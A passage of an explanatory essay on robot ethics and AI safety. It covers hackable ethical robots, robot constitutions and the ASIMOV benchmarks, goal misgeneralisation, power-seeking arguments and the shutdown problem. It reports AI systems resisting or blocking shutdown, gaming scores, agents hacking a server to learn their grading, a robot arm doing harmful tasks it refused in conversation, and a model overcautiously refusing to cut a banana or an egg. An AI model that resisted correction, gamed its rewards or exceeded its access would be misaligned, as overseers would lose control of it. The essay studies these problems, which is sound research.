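This is a problem for rules for makers, because a maker could follow every rule, install a sound Ethical Layer and still sell the robot to someone who changes one line of code. In the final version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe three ways a robot could end up behaving unethically, only the first of which requires a dishonest maker. An unscrupulous manufacturer might hide bad behaviour in a product, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. Users or support engineers might choose harmful settings, if the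 robot lets them adjust its ethics. Worst of all, attackers might hack the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

The experiment eventually changed Winfield's mind. In a blog post about the preprint, Winfield (2016) still thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and suggested that robots should need approval from a secure server before using their ethical functions. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, February 2018), he doubted that encryption or such a server would stop determined attackers, who might steal the keys. He also had serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into driverless cars at all. He argued that hackers could also attack cars without explicit ethics, but would find it harder to turn them into weapons.

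A staged demonstration can't establish how likely any of this is. Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to their own code, so they didn't measure how hard it would be for a stranger to change it. They programmed the red robot to trust every pointing gesture, whereas a real person would probably stop trusting an assistant that kept losing them money. They acknowledge that the result is "hardly surprising", given how they calculated the score. The demonstration also doesn't prove that every design is this fragile. Two readers of Winfield's blog suggested designs that might be harder to corrupt, though neither built one. One proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would shut the robot down if it predicted harm to a person. The other proposed combining the ethical score with the score for effectiveness, so that reversing the combined score would make the robot incompetent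 as well as malicious.

The experiment is also about misuse rather than loss of control, because all three versions of the robot did exactly what their programmers told them to.

### Robot constitutions

In 2009, when someone asked roboticists about building Asimov's laws into machines, they replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Many robots now run on AI models that can read English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, recalls that remark and tests whether such models can apply rules written in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that makers place before each request to the model directing a robot. The model can then judge whether an instruction breaks the rules, without anyone having to define "harm"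 in code.

Sermanet and colleagues mostly had AI models write the rules. They started with photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The first model then described several situations a robot might face in that scene and wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also wrote rules against the bad instructions, including one against pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers built more test questions from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals collect from emergency patients. Either source can yield rules, but the robot constitutions in the tests came only from the images. They still improved the model's answers to the injury questions.

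To turn thousands of rules into a constitution, a program went down the list and added each rule only if it was new and didn't conflict with those already chosen. A model then amended the rules by repeatedly generating a case in which a rule gave the wrong result and writing an amendment to cover it. For Asimov's first law, the case was life-saving surgery, and the amendment allowed the robot to minimise harm where it couldn't avoid it.

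The researchers compared these constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of test questions named after the writer. Each question describes or shows a situation and gives an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on. People label the instruction as desirable or undesirable. The alignment rate is the percentage of instructions on which the model's answer matches the human label, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers tested each constitution in an ordinary mode and an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

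| Rules given to the model | Ordinary | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine rules from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

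The top result of 84.3% averages two quite different tests, an ordinary mode and an adversary mode in which the model's values are reversed. The best generated constitution scored 26 points higher on average than no constitution, but only 4 points higher in the ordinary mode. Most of the gain came from the adversary mode, where specific rules help a lot. A model with reversed values can still apply a rule against leaving a fenced area, because the rule doesn't depend on any idea of goodness. As Sermanet and colleagues point out, the comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. For a careful maker with a well-behaved model, the 4-point gain is the more relevant figure, and two amended lines did slightly better than that.

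People can also read and edit constitutions. A hospital and a factory can have different rules, and a robot can cite the rule behind a refusal. But the winning constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so it is slow for the model to process and hard for people to review. A 32-rule version less than a twentieth as long scored 82.3%. Amendments didn't always help, and ten rounds of them made Asimov's laws worse.

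Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" to check each command before the robot carries it out. They tested whether a second check would catch the dangerous commands in seven driving situations where other researchers had tricked a model into giving one. The check caught all seven with several of the constitutions, but so did a suitably prompted model with no constitution, so much of the protection evidently came from having a second check at all. The team hasn't built the full system and warns against relying on these constitutions where people need safety guarantees.

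### What the remaining errors could mean

Even in the ordinary mode, the best generated constitution led to the wrong verdict about once in eight questions. This doesn't mean one household request in eight would end in injury, because the researchers deliberately looked for awkward situations and an alignment rate counts every kind of mistake equally. Suppose two robots each judge 100 instructions and get 12 wrong. If one refuses 12 harmless requests and the other agrees to 12 dangerous ones, they have the same alignment rate, even though the first robot's mistakes are merely annoying.

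Sermanet and colleagues saw some harmless mistakes when they tried the system on live video. The model refused to let someone cut a banana, which it classed as fragile, or an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers hesitate to call the egg verdict a mistake, since people disagree about it too. When raters disagree, an answer may be marked wrong only because it differs from the opinion used as the label. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with the raters, who could all have missed a hazard.

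More rules won't remove every error. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can foresee every consequence. Mathematicians have separately proved that no finite rulebook can certify every safe program. Interpreting a constitution also takes common sense. The researchers' example is an order to make as many paperclips as possible, which a sensible reader wouldn't take as permission to use up the planet. Rules can't fully supply that common sense, and they add less if the model already has it.

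ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark, separately tests some of the abilities a robot needs to apply a rule. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. The largest models identified the likely type of injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average, but even the top models were right only 74% of the time when asked how a particular action would change the risk. Accuracy was lower on videos than on text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

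The images tested whether models could apply rules about a robot's own body. For example, a rule might bar the robot from lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to the objects it could safely pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule. The models could read the rule, but they had to judge an object's weight or the grip it needed from a picture. Training on just 200 examples gave one Google model a lower violation rate than any of the others, so makers can reduce these errors. The models tested date from September 2025. Google DeepMind has since added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026).

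Jindal and colleagues hope that such systems will eventually meet industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how often they fail. For equipment that acts only in emergencies, the lowest of the four grades requires fewer than one failure in every ten times it is needed, and the highest requires fewer than one in ten thousand. A benchmark with a few hundred questions is far too small to show that a robot has reached the highest grade. Google DeepMind supplements the model's judgement with separate low-level systems for preventing collisions, according to its report on *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

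### From judging to acting

ASIMOV and ASIMOV-2.0 mainly test a model's judgments, but a robot has to apply those judgments while it works. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and told it to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter and unlabelled vitamins in a children's snack bowl. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four and failed in the others because the arm was clumsy. Yet when Grover showed it the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times. It also accepted all 15 harmless instructions.

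The model could evidently identify the dangers. But the control software only prompted it for the next movement towards the user's goal, and it could stop early only if it couldn't achieve that goal. The model mentioned possible harm in just 3 of its 464 responses while controlling the arm. Grover suggests adding the safety question before the first movement, which would take few extra resources. Grover has tried this only on recorded images, with one model and one arm, so nobody knows whether it would catch a danger that appears halfway through a task.

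A robot's verdicts can also change for trivial reasons. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found that adding one everyday object to the scene could reverse about a fifth of the refusals by a robot planner with a constitution.

One remedy is to have a model interpret the rules in advance and a simpler program enforce them. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates written safety rules for laboratory robots, such as which chemicals to keep apart, into conditions that software can check. During an experiment, a monitor compares each proposed action with the current state of the laboratory, then allows, changes or blocks it. This is close to what Weld and Etzioni wanted, except that a model now writes the conditions. The monitor keeps applying every condition throughout a task, but it will consistently miss any hazard the model left out of its translation.

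## Why might a well-meant goal lead a capable machine to do harm?

A goal, like a list of safety rules, protects only what somebody thought to include in it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed in May 1960. He said that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it" (Wiener, 1960).

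Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory works perfectly, and the owner could have switched it off at any time but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients with healthy muscles can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are. The stop circuit on a factory arm works because a sensor detects an approaching person, but there is no sensor to detect that a machine's purpose is slightly wrong.

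Wiener also pointed to checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People who can't follow a machine's strategy may not notice its side effects until it is too late. His most serious example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules even though the country was destroyed.

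The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". As Müller and Cannon (2021) recount in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, people give a machine a fixed objective and let it look for whatever actions achieve that objective best. In Russell's imagined example, a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want.

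### When the score leaves something out

Russell's example is extreme, but the mechanism also works on a small scale. Suppose a hospital robot carries meals and has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The hospital wants both:

true value = √*x* + √*y*

The square roots mean that each extra unit of speed or care adds less than the one before. The makers score the robot on *x* alone because speed is easier to measure than spilt soup and startled patients. This is a specification error, a gap between the goal they gave the robot and the one they meant.

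| Speed / care | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 / 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 / 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 9 / 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts out slow and over-careful improves by both measures until it reaches an even split between speed and care. Makers who tested it only up to that point would conclude that the score was a good guide. After that, a higher score means a worse result for the hospital, and each step does more damage than the last. Going from 5 to 6 units of speed lowers the hospital's result by only 0.02, but going from 9 to 10 lowers it by 0.84. A less capable robot that never got past 6 would have served the hospital better than one that achieved the highest possible score.

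In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this. In their model, people value *L* features of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's score depends on only *J* of these features, where *J* is smaller than *L*. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a scored feature and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

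That is how the hospital robot ends up taking no care at all. But a minimum isn't always a disaster, and 3.16 is merely a poor result. A second theorem covers unlimited losses under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature left out of the score must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of value, however bad, fully optimising the incomplete score leads to that level or worse, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which features the makers choose to score or on how the robot searches.

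Both theorems assume that the robot optimises completely and that nobody changes the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked at what happens without these assumptions. If the robot holds every omitted feature constant, a higher score means a better result. Weld and Etzioni's "don't disturb" conditions do something similar, but somebody still has to work out which features to protect. People can also keep revising the score to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing that it takes from the omitted features, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. The second of these conditions addresses Wiener's worry about speed. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

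Simple trained systems already make errors of this kind, and Thorstad (2026) describes two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one program for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the red brick's height, so it learned to turn the red brick on end. These failures are harmless and easy to spot, partly because the systems are weak. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a stand-in for the real goal becomes less reliable as a system gets better at optimising it.

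### When the machine learns a different goal

Even if the makers score exactly what they want, the system may learn a different goal. Training adjusts most modern AI systems until they behave in ways that earn a high score, but it doesn't write that score into them as an instruction. Several goals may produce the same behaviour during training, so the makers can't tell from the scores which one the system has learned.

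Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with agents that played simple video games. In one game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. The researchers then put the agent in levels with many keys and few chests, where it kept collecting keys it had no use for and neglected the chests. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

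This differs from ordinary incompetence, because the agent was still good at finding its way around and picking things up. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters. Better prediction helps a robot that fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, but if the robot predicts well and has learned the wrong goal, better prediction makes it more effective at pursuing that goal. Some improvements that engineers would normally make could therefore increase the harm.

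A more recent theorem suggests that the error need not be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a model in which the score gives a useful intermediate step one twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for each parcel, and its makers add 5 points for every minute on the charger, since charged robots deliver more. If a delivery takes 50 minutes, the robot averages 2 points a minute by working and 5 by staying plugged in, so its best strategy is never to deliver anything. The fault here is in the score, but an agent that had come to value charging for its own sake would behave the same way. The theorem proves that slightly confusing means with ends can be enough to cause this, though only when the goal takes long enough to reach. It can't show how often real training creates those conditions.

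Thorstad doubts that any of this carries over to advanced systems. The published examples mostly involve very simple agents, while language models are trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused for the right moral reasons. It also rejected hoarding keys. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, more varied training made agents less likely to learn the wrong goal, which partly supports Thorstad's optimism.

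Asking a model what it would do is a weak test of how it will act. In Grover's experiment, GPT-6 Astra used a robot arm to attempt harmful tasks that it declined when asked about them. This shows that good moral judgement in conversation may not guide action, though it doesn't prove that the model had a harmful goal. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are also relevant, although they had no bodies. Their interest in how they were being graded is equally consistent with a badly chosen reward and a badly learned goal, and outsiders can't easily tell which one explains it.

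### From a wrong goal to a threat to society

A robot that collects useless keys threatens nobody, so writers who argue that wrong goals could threaten society usually rely on two further ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named them in 2012, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

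Omohundro gives the example of a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. It could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it can't play at all if someone turns it off. The goal therefore gives it a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody gives it a desire to survive. Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead".

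Put together, the argument runs:

1. People may build a superintelligence, and they would find it very hard to control.
2. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good final goals.
3. Well-meaning makers may give the machine a goal that conflicts with what people want, or it may learn one in training.
4. For a wide range of final goals, it helps to stay in operation, keep the goal unchanged, become more capable and gain resources.
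5. The machine would therefore probably pursue these means.
6. It would pursue them far enough to take power from people permanently.
7. So a superintelligence could end human control of society even if its makers meant well.

The examples of the hospital robot and the key collector support only the claim that makers can end up with a machine that has the wrong goal. The rest of the argument needs separate support, and philosophers have disputed most of it.

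### Would a more intelligent machine have better goals?

Müller and Cannon accept both orthogonality and the claim that a superintelligence would be out of control, but they deny that anyone can combine the two, because they think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like a person's but greater. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

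Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much better version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it has to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", which requires considering the world beyond the game. They ask why it would then be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A machine with general enough intelligence to see that killing everyone would protect its winning record should also be able to question whether the record is worth it.

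This is a good objection to anyone who treats a superintelligence as a bigger chess program. But a machine could reflect on a goal without giving it up. It has to judge a proposed change of goal by some standard, and if its only standard is winning at Go, the change will count as a mistake. Müller and Cannon reply that this requires an extra assumption, such as that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine could see what is right without being motivated to do it. They think defenders of the argument need to state that assumption and justify it.

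In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals and answers two objections. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. Dung says this misconstrues what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. The second is that there are moral facts, and that anyone who grasps them is somewhat motivated to act on them. Dung argues that this misreads what such motivation would imply. Even if grasping a moral fact always provides some motivation, a stronger motive could presumably outweigh it.

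In a summary of the paper, Dung acknowledges that the opposite view is appealing and repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. A general tendency is reassuring about the average case, but exceptions matter more when nobody can stop the machine.

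Even so, a possible danger may be unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that a clever machine could have bad goals, then proceeding as if they had shown that it probably would. The orthogonality thesis can't show how likely bad goals are. That requires evidence about training, so specification errors and learned goals matter more to the argument than the abstract thesis does.

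### Do most goals really lead to the same means?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. Sia is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, and knowing how much it values one outcome doesn't help predict how much it values any other. Gallow then asks which choices Sia would probably make.

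In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to choose either of any two options. Over a series of decisions, some biases appear, including a tendency to keep its options open. Suppose Sia can take the first of ten prizes now, which ends the game, or wait and choose from the other nine. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times in ten.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. In a simple case, it can keep them and later choose freely between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three. This supports Omohundro and Bostrom on one point, and it makes a machine seem less likely to revise a bad goal, as Müller and Cannon hope it would. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem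 for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but none towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. Keeping options open can mean risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Its desires are more likely to favour roulette, because it can lead to more choices. Acquiring resources can also delay a goal, as it would for a robot that wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible.

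These results count against the claim that danger follows from intelligence alone. They are less reassuring about real machines, because nobody will build a robot with random desires. Makers will train robots to finish long and difficult jobs, and many of those jobs are easier for a robot that keeps running and has money, tools and access to computers. But training can also give a machine desires that restrain it. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument and concludes that the real dangers call for "more careful empirical work".

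Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent, the agent won't necessarily seek it, and that an agent could seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without destroying all their rivals. On this view, imperfect goals aren't enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a machine would have to put far too little weight on human freedom, or so much on something else that nothing could outweigh it.

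Some researchers have tried to prove that machines would seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, count the ways an agent could value the states it might reach. In a simplified version, a robot can shut down or end up in any of five other states. If its values are shuffled among the six at random, shutdown ranks highest only one time in six, so most sets of values favour staying on. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the robot only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most robots would now choose Dreamland. Either there is an easy way to make machines harmless, or counting possible values is a poor way to predict what a trained machine will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing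 the road than to help her, but that doesn't make most people likely to harm her.

### What present-day systems can show

Current machines provide the most evidence that makers can end up with the wrong goal. The tomato program and the key collector are two examples, although both are simple and neither did any damage. Thorstad may be right that broad training prevents the crudest mistakes, but the charging robot illustrates how a fairly subtle one might be enough to cause harm.

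Vanderelst and Winfield's robot also provides some evidence that the same skill can serve different purposes, since it could use the same predictions to help its partner or to mislead it. But Müller and Cannon already accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence. To test their objection, researchers would need to see whether a machine rejects its goals when it can examine them and has good reason to reject them.

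The Hugging Face hack is some evidence that machines pursue useful means that nobody told them to pursue. The agents broke in because it helped them with a test, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument, and this didn't take a superintelligence. The hack is much weaker evidence that a machine would seek lasting power over people, since they broke in to get information for one task. Good behavior by present systems can't settle whether a machine would seek such power either, because a machine might leave people alone only because it has no chance of taking power.

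## Can a capable machine be made to accept correction and shutdown?

Makers can tolerate a wrong goal as long as the machine lets them fix it. If a nurse can stop a hospital robot that rushes its rounds, and an engineer can then change how it is scored, the only harm is some spilt soup. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee that people can keep improving a flawed score also holds only if the robot doesn't obstruct the revisions. But many goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on and unchanged, so a capable machine may have a reason to obstruct revisions.

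### What a stop button assumes

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If a machine knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down also depends on what the machine wants. In Thornley's sense, a machine "wants" something if it acts as though it did, whether or not it has feelings.

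A separate stop circuit cuts the power however clever the robot's software is, if somebody uses it. Engineers can put the circuit out of the robot's reach, but the person at the button has to learn of the problem, often from the robot itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. This becomes harder when a machine can plan broadly enough to consider disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other machines that don't have one.

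They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though it has reasons to resist. A corrigible machine must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. repair safety measures such as the shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new machines or programs it creates.

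Meeting these requirements takes much more than obedience. For example, a robot that stops on command but never reports a loose shutdown button fails the third requirement.

### Rewarding a machine for shutting down

An obvious idea is to give the machine points for shutting down. Suppose a robot expects 10 points for finishing its work, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button first. It can block the button or press it itself, and either costs 1 point. Its best choice depends on the reward for shutting down:

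| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

The robot blocks the button if the reward is too low. If the reward is too high, it presses the button itself or, if it can't reach the button, might misbehave on purpose so that someone else will press it. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. A reward of exactly 10 works here, but only until the robot's prospects change. If the robot finds a way to make the job worth 15 points, leaving the button alone is worth 12.5 and blocking it is worth 14, so the robot blocks it.

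Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed adjusting the reward continually, so that a robot always expects as much from being shut down as from carrying on. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the robot's total after a press is:

shutdown score + (what it expected to earn with no press) − (the shutdown score it expected)

The robot will then make no effort to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, but it will also make no effort to ensure that the button works. For example, if it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it will leave out their stop function if doing so saves even a second of work.

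The adjustment also gives the robot a reason to arrange its own shutdown when it is unlucky. Suppose the robot gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the robot could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the robot earns 10 points, so the adjustment would give it 10 points on tails as well. Building the arm therefore raises the robot's average score from 5 points to 10.

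Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception as a solution, because a machine that still gains by misleading people has a reason to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. "Shut down" is also hard to define for a robot halfway through constructing a building, since dropping control of the heavy machinery could kill someone. They present their work as a set of toy models and conclude that nobody had yet solved the problem.

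### Russell's three principles and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell's alternative is to change what the machine is sure of. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as far as possible.
2. It is uncertain at first about what those values are.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

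A coffee-fetching robot that follows these principles should treat someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that fetching the coffee is a mistake.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this question mathematically. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff from acting is the action's value to the person, which only the person knows.

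Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the person always judges correctly, its choices are worth:

- acting alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether to block its planned action, and that it gains if it is uncertain whether the action would do good or harm. This is because such a person blocks the action only when it would do harm.

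Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then:

value of deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by acting alone. That can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

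A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it values acting alone at 10 and deferring at 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that the human judges wrongly. Deferring is equally good if the human never errs, and worse otherwise. The robot would make the same calculation even if the action were really worth −20.

### When deference might fail

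The robot may have the wrong idea of what human values could be. Soares and colleagues had already raised this problem with uncertain machines. In their example, a machine aims to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. When its horrified makers try to turn it off, it resists because people would be less satisfied without the drugs. The machine was unsure how to satisfy people, but it never doubted that maximising inner satisfaction was the right goal. In terms of the game, the possibilities it considered didn't include the true value of the action, so pressing the switch couldn't correct its mistake.

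Deference can also fade as the robot learns. Suppose that after months of watching people it thinks the action is good with probability 0.98. Acting alone is now worth 9.4, and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*. The robot will now bypass anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time, whereas it previously tolerated errors up to a third of the time. Under Russell's second principle the machine may never be completely certain, but this robot bypasses people while it is still uncertain. People lose little if its confidence is justified, but if it has learned the wrong lesson, they lose the off switch when they need it, and they may not be able to tell which case they are in.

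Makers could keep the robot more uncertain about the goal than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and decide for itself.

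The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. But a robot in a burning building may have seen a blocked staircase that its operator hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where each side knows things the other doesn't. It finds that giving either side more information can make the robot defer either more or less often, so better communication doesn't always make a robot easier to switch off.

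### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks a more general question: what would a machine's preferences have to look like for it to leave its button alone? He imagines a machine that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. His three theorems say, roughly:

1. A machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
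2. A machine that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one preference or the other.
3. A machine patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The third result is a problem for makers because robots need patience for long jobs. A patient robot might accept a week of poor work to keep its shutdown button from being pressed for the following year.

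These results depend on conditions that look harmless. For instance, the first theorem assumes that the machine plans by predicting its own later choices, and that its preferences about tampering with the button depend only on what happens afterwards. Thornley uses the conditions to search for a solution, since a machine that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them. At first glance, he found none that makers could clearly train a useful machine to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

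Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorems overlook how a request to stop can change what a machine prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It could infer from an urgent request that carrying on could be disastrous. If it respected people's wishes, it would also be reluctant to tamper with the shutdown button after such a request, so one of Thornley's conditions would not hold. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a machine to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that a machine, like the often disobedient dog, can fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

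This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems show useful machines would fight shutdown during a catastrophe. But it relies on the machine treating human alarm as informative, as in the off-switch game, and the machine in the opiates example wouldn't. Thorstad also limits the argument to existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. A fleet of delivery robots that ignored stop commands could do a lot of damage without causing one.

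### A machine with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The machine would prefer earning more this week to earning less this week, but it would have no preference between running for a week and running for a year. This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because a machine that did so would prefer the longer run if it came with a small bonus. That is why Armstrong's adjustment needs constant recalculation. Thornley wants the machine to still have no preference when such a bonus is added, in the way that someone torn between becoming a vet and becoming a pianist may be just as torn if the vet's salary rises by £100.

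Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried this with agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. As Thorstad describes, they measured how evenly each agent chose between the possible lengths *l*:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> Pr(*l*)

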